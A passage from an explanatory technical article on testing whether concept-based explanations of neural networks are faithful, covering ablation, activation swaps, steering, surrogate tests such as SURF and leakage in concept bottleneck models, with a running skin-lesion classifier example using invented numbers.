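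For the location test, Aysel and colleagues made a heatmap for each concept by weighting the network's last grid of activations with the CAV. The results for the most important concept were close to what a randomly placed region of the same size would achieve:

| Share of the image in the region | Correct centre inside | Expected from a random region |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 | 33.4% | 25% |
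| 1/2 | 59.0% | 50% |

The heatmap for "grey leg" covered a whole nuthatch. The annotations marked each of 12 body parts with a single point, so the researchers could test only 89 of the 112 concepts, and a heatmap could miss the annotated point while still overlapping the right body part. The researchers describe their metrics as sanity checks and expect a bottleneck model trained on labels for every image to do better.

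The hospital's engineer can easily draw the same heatmap for her ruler CAV. If it is consistently brightest on the lesion across photographs, the CAV may represent some feature of the lesions that doctors choose to measure. Activations in late layers also mix information from neighbouring parts of the picture, so she should check some photographs in which the ruler is far from the lesion.

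## Testing whether the model uses the concept

As the tree unit in the ski-resort example showed, a unit can match its label perfectly and still have no effect on the output, because the later layers give it no weight. Another unit may also cancel its contribution. In both cases, researchers call the concept encoded but not used.

To find out whether the network uses the unit, the engineer has to change something and measure how the output responds. With $a(x)$ as the unit's activation, $r(x)$ as the rest of the layer and $F$ as the later layers, the effect of replacing the activation with another number $z$ is

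$$\Delta = F(z, r(x)) - F(a(x), r(x)).$$

### Four interventions

#### Changing the input

The engineer edits the ruler out of a photograph and compares the network's scores before and after. If the score stays the same across many kinds of ruler and lesion, the network doesn't use rulers. As in the earlier test of a unit's activations, the control is to edit out a patch of plain skin of the same size.

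Editing the photograph tests the whole network. To test one unit, the engineer repeats the edit while holding that unit at its activation on the original photograph. If the score falls as far as before, the ruler's effect does not pass through that unit. If it falls less, the difference between the two drops estimates how much of the effect passes through the unit.

#### Ablation

Ablation removes what the unit contributes on a particular input. Zero ablation sets $z = 0$, mean ablation sets $z$ to the unit's average over a dataset, and resample ablation takes $z$ from another input chosen at random. The choice of method matters for units that are never near zero. If a unit's activation is 5 on ordinary photographs and 7 on photographs with rulers, replacing 7 with 5 removes the 2 that came from the ruler, while replacing it with zero also removes the 5 that the later layers always receive.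 A sparse-autoencoder feature is usually zero, so zero ablation usually avoids this problem.

The result counts against the claim if the melanoma score doesn't change on ruler photographs, or changes just as much on photographs without rulers. One control is to ablate random units from the same layer that contribute about as much, where a unit's contribution is its change in activation times the length of its outgoing weight vector. Another is to check whether the ablation changes an output that should be unrelated to rulers.

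#### Swapping activations between two inputs

A swap can test a more specific prediction. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron that supposedly represents years:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but with the recorded activation in place of the neuron's own.
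3. Check whether the model now answers 2001.

If the model still answers 2024, or gives any other answer than the expected one, the swap has failed, so general damage to the model is unlikely to be mistaken for success. One control is to swap the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Another is to take the activation from a sentence with the same year but different wording, which should leave the answer at 2024.

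#### Steering

Steering adds to a unit's activation or fixes it at a high value. If the label describes the unit's effect on the output, steering the unit should shift the output towards the label's subject. If steering random units shifts the output that way just as much, the test doesn't support the label as a description of that unit's effect. The comparison is fair only if steering each unit disturbs the model equally, because almost any large enough change will alter the output.

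### Testing GPT-4's explanations of neurons

Huang and colleagues tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The labels came from OpenAI's 2023 project, which covered about 300,000 neurons.

For the observational test, the researchers sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. A language model listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and wrote a sentence around each one. The researchers also searched a large corpus for texts that activated each neuron and checked whether those texts fitted its label. On average, about a third of the texts that fitted a label did not activate its neuron (precision 0.64), and half of the texts that activated a neuron did not fit its label (recall 0.50). F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for labels paired with random neurons.

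Among these labels, simulation score and F1 were almost uncorrelated (−0.1). The researchers suggest this is because the simulation test mixes top-activating texts with random ones, and such a mix rarely reveals that a label is too broad.

Some of the errors were systematic. The neuron labelled "small or minor changes" was about as active on big or major changes. Another, labelled "days of the week", was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and was inactive on some days that didn't follow "on".

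#### The intervention test

For the second test, the researchers chose six common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which together covered about 27% of the labels. They wrote two tasks for each concept, such as completing "The capital of Canada is", and confirmed that GPT-2 XL solved them. They then swapped activations between 256 pairs of inputs per task and counted how often the output changed as predicted.

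The researchers swapped groups of neurons ranging from 1% of a layer to the whole layer. They chose each group by GPT-4's labels and scores, by how well the neurons' activations matched the concept on the test inputs, or at random. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels did about as well as random ones. Only those for numbers did better, but they still did far worse than the neurons chosen by activation. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the predicted way on any task.

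Single neurons may still have effects that this test misses, because it counts only complete changes of answer. A neuron that halves the model's preference for "2024" over "2001" scores the same as one that does nothing. A neuron might also matter for some task the researchers didn't try. But these limits also applied to the neurons chosen by activation, and in the first layer the best-matching 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. An engineer who wants to change how a model handles a concept should therefore choose neurons by their measured activations on labelled texts, and expect to need hundreds of them.

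### Describing the effect on the output

One response to these results is to write labels from what a feature does to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* proposes two ways to do this:

- VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction $v_f$ by the matrix $W_U$ that turns the model's final activations into a score for each token. The result, $W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_f)$, shows which tokens the feature favours directly.
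- TokenChange fixes the feature at a high value on 32 short random texts and records which tokens' scores change most.

A language model then writes a label from the list of tokens. VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication, but it ignores the layers between the feature and the output. It also works worse for features in early layers. TokenChange runs the model with the feature changed, so it includes the effects of those layers between the feature and the output.

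To test a label, the researchers had the model continue openings such as "I think" while they steered either the labeled feature or one of two random features. They adjusted the steering strength so that each feature changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A language model then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing right.

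In Gemma-2's residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to), feature labels written from activating texts led to the right choice 49% of the time. VocabProj labels reached 57% and TokenChange labels 55%. Labels that combined all three sources reached about 66% and also described the activating inputs better than labels from any single source. For features in the model's feed-forward layers, even the best labels reached only 45–50%. The researchers describe the output test as fairly noisy.

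#### An agent that tests both ends

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, an agent that proposes separate labels for a feature's inputs and outputs, runs experiments on the feature, and revises the labels for up to ten rounds. It tests the input label on texts that should activate the feature and on closely related texts that should not. It scores the output label by the share of the total increase in token scores that the label covers, minus a penalty for covering tokens that the feature suppresses.

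On 100 Gemma-2 features, DAFI's input score was 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, an earlier agent that tests only inputs. Its output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. DAFI's real advantage is probably smaller, because it revises its labels to improve the same scores used in the comparison, while TokenChange writes one description and doesn't revise it. DAFI also used about 157 times as many language-model tokens per feature as TokenChange, which is a lot for a whole autoencoder but may be worthwhile for the few features an engineer suspects.

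The two labels often differed. Of 215 features with well-supported input and output labels, 29.3% had labels with the same meaning, 63.7% had labels with different but related meanings, and 7.0% had labels with no established connection. In the earlier study, 41% of 100 features had similar input and output descriptions. The two studies classified the features differently, but both suggest that an input label alone is a poor guide to what most features do.

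### Why successful steering doesn't confirm a label

Liu and colleagues describe a feature that is active on "tourism" and, when amplified, promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Steering would seem to confirm the label "holiday destinations", although they found that the feature activates on "tourism". Another feature is active on the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". Steering would seem to refute the label "progress", although it correctly describes the inputs that activate the feature.

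Steering also wouldn't show the hospital whether the unit labelled "ruler" actually detects pen marks, because raising its activation would raise the melanoma score either way. Steering sets the activation directly instead of computing it from a photograph, so the hospital can tell the two labels apart only by comparing the unit's activations on photographs with rulers and photographs with pen marks.

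Even a label for the output can pass the test with three sets of texts too easily, because the alternatives come from random features. Closer alternatives would make the test stricter, as with shuffled labels. The engineer should also steer at several strengths, including ones the unit reaches on ordinary inputs. If a unit never exceeds 2 in normal use, an effect that appears only at 20 is weak evidence that the model uses it.

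### Activations the model never produces

More generally, an intervention that changes one activation and leaves the others alone can create a combination that no real input would produce. The model's response to that combination may be weak evidence of how the model normally works.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions can easily move activations away from their natural distribution, even when every number comes from a real input. Suppose two neurons' activations always lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. One input gives $(1, 0)$ and another gives $(0, 1)$. Copying the first neuron's activation from the first input into the second gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the circle because it is $\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. The researchers also found this shift in three common methods: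 adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping learned directions.

They built a small circuit to show why this can mislead. Three hidden units add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural inputs. The experimenter subtracts the average activations for class B from those for class A and adds the difference to the activations for each class B input.

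| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both decisions change to class A, as they would in a successful experiment, but the first changes only because of unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. When the researchers moved the altered activations to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations, unit 3 became inactive and the decision no longer changed.

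Grant and colleagues don't reject such experiments. A shift in the activations doesn't undermine a claim about the output if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute, and whether it matters depends on the claim. For example, if the engineer plans to suppress the unit permanently, she needs to know how the network responds to suppression, even if the activations are unnatural. The objection is more serious if she wants to infer why the unmodified network made a mistake. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and repeating it in several contexts, because a change that seems harmless in one context can alter the output in another.

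#### Checking how far the activations moved

For example, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares activations in Google's Gemma 3 before and after steering, swapping and adding noise. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.99, and the ratio of their lengths stayed between 0.91 and 1.10. Between activations from ordinary inputs, the similarity mostly ranged from 0.997 to 1.000 and the ratio from 0.90 to 1.11.

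The similarity figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the activations stayed natural, because ordinary inputs were already almost identical by this measure. They may share one very large component, which would hide changes in everything else. The paper's control is more convincing. The same interventions at the next token position moved the activations about as far but had a markedly different effect on the model's expressed confidence. If unnatural activations alone caused the effect, we would expect similar effects at both positions.

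### Backup pathways

An ablation can also have too little effect, because another part of the model makes up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports this in a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. When the researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. The model had been trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and might have been expected to encourage backups.

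Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single attention heads, the smaller parts that make up an attention layer. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's score with the change in that score after ablation:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct contribution}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 directly but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

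Part of this repair comes from simple rescaling. Before computing token scores, the model divides its final activations by their overall size, $S$. Removing a head usually makes this size smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If the new size is $S'$ and nothing else changes,

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct contribution}.$$

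With a score of 15, a direct contribution of 0.5 and $S/S' = 1.02$, the change is $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. The 2% change in scale therefore hides more than half of the head's direct contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. They closely examined one head and found that, among the tokens where it mattered most, the size fell on 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

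As in the earlier example of two units that both detect rulers, the engineer can edit the input to remove the concept from the backup too, or ablate all the units that match the concept at once. If she only wants to know whether suppressing one unit will fix the false alarms, the backup doesn't make the ablation misleading, because it will still be there after the repair.

### Large damage from no particular concept

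A large effect from removing a feature isn't always evidence that the feature matters. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), removing a single autoencoder feature from GPT-2 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 17%. But when Delisle and Tan retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, about 47 of the 50 features with the largest effects when removed had no counterpart in the new one, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

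They trace this to a few extremely large activations, which put most of the variation in a layer along one direction. The autoencoder can rebuild that direction from several features that each point only partly along it. Suppose two features point along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, and each has an activation of 50. Together they give $(60, 0)$, because their second components cancel. Removing the first feature leaves $(30, -40)$. The $-40$ was never in the model's own activations, and it may do great damage even if the removed feature represents nothing in particular.

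The evidence supports this account. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of a feature outside the dominant direction, they reproduced 88–100% of the average damage in four models. The problem was strong in GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B but absent in two Gemma-2 models, where less of the variation lay along one direction. It also disappeared for autoencoders whose training directly penalized large activations.

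For an existing autoencoder, the simplest remedy is to exclude features whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more. This removed at most 4% of the active features, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 then recurred across training runs. In GPT-2, the new top 50 affected the prediction error only about an eighth as much, on average, as the original top 50.

A feature that recurs in another run isn't necessarily useful, so the researchers also tested whether features controlled the model's choice between "is" and "are". They selected five of the top 50 features and swapped in activations from a sentence with a different subject, to make the model switch verbs. As a control, they swapped in activations from a sentence where only another noun had changed, which should not affect the verb. A swap counted as a success only if it passed both tests. With the original rankings,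 the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. After the exclusion, the rates were 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%. The corrected ranking is better, but a high rank is still weak evidence that a feature controls a particular behaviour.

An engineer who ablates an autoencoder feature should use the model's output with the full reconstruction as her baseline, because replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction can change the output before she removes anything. She needs this baseline even when the reconstruction score is high. Delisle and Tan's autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variation in the activations but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction.

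### An example with controls

Suppose the hospital's engineer has two suspicious units, A and B, both labelled "ruler". She takes 100 new photographs of harmless moles with rulers and 100 without. Her network also estimates whether a photograph is blurred, which should not depend on rulers. She replaces each unit's activation with its average on ruler-free photographs, and does the same for 99 randomly chosen units of similar size. The table shows the average changes in log-odds, using invented numbers.

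| Intervention | Melanoma, with rulers | Melanoma, without rulers | Blur, with rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit out the ruler | −1.20 | – | −0.06 |
| Edit out an equal patch of skin | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Edit out the ruler but hold unit A | −0.52 | – | −0.05 |
| Ablate unit A | −0.70 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Ablate unit B | −0.80 | −0.76 | −0.90 |
| Ablate a control unit (average of 99) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

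Unit B has the larger effect on the ruler photographs, but it lowers the melanoma score almost as much when there is no ruler and changes the blur estimate even more, so its effect looks like general damage. Unit A's effect is largely confined to the melanoma score on photographs with rulers.

Unit A's effect is −0.65 after the control units' average is subtracted. If the differences between photographs have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval runs from about −0.85 to −0.45. If none of the 99 control units has as large an effect, unit A ranks first among the 100, which a randomly chosen unit would have a 1% chance of doing. The 1% figure applies only if the engineer chose unit A before seeing the ablation results.

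The ruler itself accounts for $1.20 - 0.10 = 1.10$, so ablating unit A removes about 59% of the ruler's effect. Holding unit A fixed during the edit gives a similar result, reducing the fall in the score by 0.68. The rest of the ruler's effect probably reaches the score through other units, though the shares need not add up exactly in a non-linear network.

The remaining part matters for the repair. The network gives one harmless mole log-odds of 0.8, or a 69% probability of melanoma. Removing the ruler lowers the probability to 40%, but ablating unit A lowers it only to 52%. If the hospital flags everything above 50%, the mole would still be flagged after unit A is suppressed, even though the network clearly uses the unit.

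## Testing whether a set of concepts accounts for the output

Unit A accounts for only part of the ruler's effect, and an explanation can also omit a cause entirely. Suppose a tool explains the melanoma score with five skin features and an importance for each, but doesn't list rulers. The engineer won't find the fault by reading that list.

She can test the list by calculating the score it implies and comparing that with the network's own score. With invented numbers:

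| Photographs of harmless moles | Log-odds implied by the list | Log-odds from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Without rulers | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| With rulers | −0.9 | 0.2 |

The list accounts for the output on ordinary photographs but falls short by 1.1 when there is a ruler. She can tell from this gap which photographs to look at, but not what the missing concept is.

### Surrogate tests

A surrogate is a function that computes outputs from an explanation. If $y(x)$ is the model's output, $E(x)$ the explanation and $s$ the surrogate, the test averages a distance $d\big(y(x), s(E(x))\big)$ over many inputs. The result depends heavily on the choice of $s$. Kumar and Ahuja argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026) that $s$ should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the reasoning a reader has to do to get from the explanation to the prediction.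 They also want $s$ to use every part of the explanation and $d$ to cover all the classes.

Their own test, SURF, works at the network's final layer:

1. For each class $i$, take the directions that the explanation method found and their importances $\alpha_{i,k}$.
2. For each image, compute the strength $u_{i,k}$ of each concept. For a plain direction $v_{i,k}$ and activations $h$, this is $h \cdot v_{i,k}$.
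3. Multiply each strength by its importance and add the results: $\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}u_{i,k}$.
4. Compare $\hat{y}_i$ with the network's score $y_i$ for every class.

The surrogate needs no training and has the same form as the final layer, which computes each class score as $h \cdot f_i$ plus an offset. This dot product equals the length of $f_i$ (the importance) times the projection of $h$ onto the direction of $f_i$ (the concept).

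For $N$ images and $C$ classes, the two error measures are

$$\text{SURF}_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{C}|y_i - \hat{y}_i|, \qquad \text{SURF}_{\text{EMD}} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{C}|p_i - \hat{p}_i|,$$

where $p$ and $\hat{p}$ are the probabilities computed from the two sets of scores. The second measure gives the share of probability that would have to move between classes to make the surrogate match the network, so it runs from 0 to 1. Kumar and Ahuja use both because the scores have no fixed scale, while the probabilities mostly reflect the top class.

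#### A check on the tests themselves

To compare SURF with older tests, Kumar and Ahuja made three explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. The first, which was perfectly faithful, used the final layer's own weights, with one direction per class. The second kept those directions but replaced the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1. The third had random directions and random importances. They applied three tests to each explanation, using a network that sorts photographs into about 100 kinds of object.

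The two older tests come from methods for finding concepts. ICE's test rebuilds the layer's activations from the concepts and feeds the rebuilt activations to the network's own final layer. ConceptSHAP's test trains a second network, with about a million parameters, to rebuild them. Each cell gives the share of images for which the surrogate and the network predicted the same class, followed by the probability error.

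| Explanation | SURF | ICE's test | ConceptSHAP's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 0 | 100%, 0 | 9.0%, 0.865 |
| Random importances | 97.5%, 0.862 | 100%, 0 | 9.0%, 0.865 |
| Everything random | 1.3%, 0.883 | 3.3%, 0.882 | 97.6%, 0.125 |

ICE's test ignores the importances, so it gave random importances a perfect score. ConceptSHAP's test gave its highest score to the explanation that contained no information, apparently because about 100 random directions preserve enough of the activations for a trained network to recover the class. ConceptSHAP's test also failed on the perfect explanation. This seems to be a training problem, since the second network's input in that case was almost identical to the class scores.

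SURF ranked the three explanations correctly, but its zero for the perfect explanation was guaranteed because that explanation and the surrogate have the same formula. Its probability error also barely separates the second row from the third. The random importances probably shrank all the scores, which makes the probabilities nearly even whatever the directions are, so some of the error comes from the scores' scale. An engineer could fit a single scale factor on separate images and report the error with and without it.

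#### Why agreement on the top class misleads

With random importances, the surrogate's top class still matched the network's 97.5% of the time. The right class probably has a much larger projection than the others on most photographs, so it remains the largest after multiplication by almost any positive number.

An invented example with three classes shows how much this can hide:

| | Ski resort | Mountain | Street |
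|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| True importance | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Network's score | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Network's probability | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Random importance | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Surrogate's score | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Surrogate's probability | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

The network and the surrogate both choose "ski resort", but the surrogate makes "mountain" more than six times as likely as the network does. The score error is 1.83 and the probability error is 0.38. Someone debugging the network usually cares about cases where two classes are close, and an explanation like this one would often give the wrong answer in those cases.

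### How existing methods score

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that find concepts without labels, allowing each of them five concepts per class. These are the results for the object photographs:

| Method | Score error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
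| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Even for the autoencoder, almost a fifth of the probability was on the wrong classes. ICE agreed with the network on 98.9% of photographs, yet its probability error was 0.628. But on a task with many yes-or-no facial attributes, MCD's surrogate did better than the autoencoder's, matching the attributes 96.6% of the time compared with 81.9%. On an age estimation task, the autoencoder's surrogate was off by 3.67 years. That is a large gap for a network whose own estimates missed the true age by 5.14 years on average, according to the appendix of the paper's 2025 version.

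The researchers give two main reasons for the poor results. Most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, so the concepts describe other images badly. Three methods (ICE, MCD and HU-MCD) account for the full score only with an added remainder that people can't interpret, and the explanation shown to the user leaves this remainder out.

For some methods, the SURF error may also be large for a third reason, because the importances need not be weights that one can multiply and add. CRAFT, for example, gets its importances from a sensitivity analysis. A large error means the reader can't reconstruct the output from what the method displays, but the concepts may still be real.

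SURF applies only to the final layer, because the steps from any earlier layer to the output are not linear. An explanation can also score well without being informative. The perfect explanation has no error, but its only concept for "melanoma" is the network's own melanoma direction, which gives the engineer no information about rulers. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend using SURF together with a test of how understandable the concepts are.

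### Replacing activations with their reconstruction

An engineer can test a sparse autoencoder at any layer by replacing the layer's activations $v$ with the reconstruction $\hat{v}$, running the rest of the model as usual, and measuring how much worse the model performs. For language models, the usual measure is cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

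Delisle and Tan measured this increase in loss in nine language models. It ranged from 0.080 nats in Gemma-2-9B to 0.238 in Pythia-6.9B, raising perplexity by 8% to 27%. In Qwen-2.5-7B it was 0.115 nats. When they kept the layer's dominant direction out of the autoencoder and restored it afterwards, the increase in loss fell by 44% in Qwen but by no more than 11% in any other model.

*Tree SAE* (2026) reports this measure alongside the share of variance explained, and an engineer should do the same. Qwen's autoencoder explains nearly all the variance, but replacing the activations with its reconstructions still raised perplexity by 12%.

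Many researchers convert the cost into a percentage of performance recovered:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_0 - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_0 - L},$$

where $L$ is the model's normal cross-entropy, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the value with the reconstruction and $L_0$ the value with the layer set to zero. GPT-2's figures were 3.958 and 4.038. If setting the layer to zero gave 10 nats, the recovery would be 98.7%. The percentage looks high mainly because a model with a missing layer is so bad. Kumar and Ahuja make a related objection to cross-entropy, which they consider useful for comparing autoencoders but hard to interpret for a single one.

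#### What the remainder may hide

The difference $v - \hat{v}$ contains whatever the features leave out, and it is hard to tell what that is from the average loss over ordinary text. Suppose the model needs this difference for one token in 1,000, and its loss on that token rises by 5 nats without it. The average loss then rises by only 0.005 nats, far less than the increases Delisle and Tan measured. If the fault lies in those rare cases, reading every feature label won't reveal it.

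The hospital's engineer should therefore run the test on the model's failures. Suppose she takes 100 messages that the model falsely marked as urgent and 100 that really were urgent, with similar original scores. With the reconstruction in place, the model still marks 97 of the urgent messages as urgent, but only 70 of the non-urgent ones. General damage from the reconstruction might explain about three of the 30 changes. The rest suggest that part of the cause is in the remainder, which no feature label can describe. For the other 70 messages, the features are enough to produce the mistake, so it makes sense to look for the cause among the features.

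### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model computes its output only from concept scores, but the named concepts may still not fully account for the output. Each score is a number between 0 and 1, and it can carry information beyond the concept it is named after, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the score for "irregular border" is 0.9 when the border is irregular and there is a ruler in the photograph, and 0.7 when the border is irregular and there is no ruler. Both scores are correct if anything above 0.5 counts as "present", but the second part of the model can still use the difference between them to detect the ruler.

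*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) describes how an incomplete list of concepts can cause leakage. A model recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list, so training may make the grade score also reflect any available hint of spread. In that case, a doctor who corrects the grade changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

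#### Measuring the extra information

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, $I(a, b)$, which says how much knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. The total uncertainty about $b$ is its entropy, $H(b)$. If $c_i$ is the true concept label, $\hat{c}_i$ the model's score and $y$ the correct output, their concepts-task leakage is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

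Suppose half the lesions are melanomas, so $H(y)$ is 1 bit. If the true label for "irregular border" matches the diagnosis 80% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, the label carries 0.278 bits about the diagnosis. If the model's score for that concept matches the diagnosis 95% of the time, with errors balanced in the same way, the score carries 0.714 bits, and the leakage is 0.436. A second measure does the same for pairs of concepts, to show whether one concept's score contains information about another.

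Measuring ordinary accuracy can miss all of this. On artificial images of 3D shapes, the researchers trained two models that both had perfect concept and label accuracy to three decimal places. They then replaced the predicted concept scores with the true values, which should not reduce accuracy. One model did as well as a final part trained on the true concepts. The other scored 67 percentage points lower because it had relied on extra information in its predicted scores.

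Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The lowest correlation was for photographs of skin lesions, so the measure may be less reliable for the hospital. Leakage fell when training put more weight on predicting the concepts correctly, but it didn't reach zero.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the output, then trains one classifier on the true labels of the lowest-ranked concepts and another on the model's scores for them. If the second classifier does much better, the scores contain information about the output that they shouldn't. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) also trains classifiers to estimate this extra information, and finds that the choice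 of classifier affects how stable the estimate is. It tests the measure mainly on synthetic data.

#### A test that needs no concept labels

The quickest check, from *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026), is to round each of the model's concept scores to 0 or 1. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model predicts are present, so a model that uses only the concepts should perform about as well as before.

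Researchers ran the test on pictures of invented robots, where they knew the true rule. One bottleneck model had been trained on concept labels generated by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6% when the researchers corrected every concept. Rounding the models' own concept predictions lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so wrong corrections can't have caused the drop, and the models must have relied on information that rounding removed.

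Rounding also discards legitimate information about uncertainty. A score of 0.55, for example, may mean that the border is hard to see. A small drop in performance after rounding is therefore weak evidence of leakage. If true labels are available, the engineer can also test the model with those in place of the scores. If the true labels improve performance and rounding reduces it, leakage is less likely to be the main problem.

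One way to stop the leak is to pass only yes-or-no answers to the second part of the model, as hard concept bottleneck models do (*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2025). But this doesn't supply a concept that is missing from the list. In the robot study, 40% of the test robots had a type of foot that never appeared in training and had no concept of its own. With every listed concept corrected, the model got 77% of these robots right and 92% of the others. With a complete list, the figures were 91% and 93%.

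Some newer designs deliberately let extra information from the image reach the output, which could in principle make up for a missing concept. None of the three that Skirzyński and colleagues tested did better than an ordinary network, even with every concept corrected. In one of them, a separate classifier could read the missing concept, foot shape, from the model's internal values with 99% accuracy, but the model made little use of it.

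### Building the concepts into the model

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for a surrogate by changing the network. It places a sparse autoencoder inside an image classifier and passes on only the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the output can't depend on anything the reconstruction leaves out. The other layers are B-cos layers, which have no offsets. On any one image, each layer acts as a weighted sum whose weights depend on the image. A class score is therefore exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, whichever layer the concepts come from.

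Adding the autoencoder to B-cos networks lowered their accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3 percentage points. In one example, the model misclassified a basketball photograph as volleyball. Concepts that the researchers recognized as a ball, jerseys and limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball scores, while one other concept contributed only to the volleyball score. An engineer can use this to decide which concepts to examine first.

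The sum of the concepts' contributions describes the rebuilt model, so it can't explain a mistake made by the network a hospital already uses. Someone also has to check that each concept's name matches what it represents. Removing a concept with a contribution of 2 won't necessarily lower the score by 2, because the weights of the remaining concepts can change. When the researchers removed concepts in order of contribution, the scores fell faster than with earlier importance measures, although they had to rerun the test without a small group of concepts that contributed to every decision.

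In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) test the narrower question of whether a concept's score responds to the right part of the image. They divided each of 40 retinal photographs into about seven regions, made 50 versions with different regions blacked out, and recorded how the scores for lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc changed. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between how much of a concept's evidence they hid and how much its score changed.

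The results varied by concept, and which concept scored higher depended on the model the concepts came from. For a vision-language model, the correlation across four datasets was 0.58–0.71 for vessels and 0.18–0.45 for lesions. For MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, it was 0.13–0.50 for vessels and 0.41–0.62 for lesions. A single average for an explanation method would hide these differences, so the engineer should test each concept she plans to rely on.

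These tests don't involve a diagnosis, so they can't show that the three concepts account for a diagnosis. ConceptSMILE fits a surrogate, but the surrogate predicts changes in the concept scores. For MedSAM, a linear surrogate explained 65% of the variation and a set of decision trees explained 85%. The lower figure is more relevant by Kumar and Ahuja's standard, because few readers could work through the trees in their heads.

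### Complete lists and readable lists

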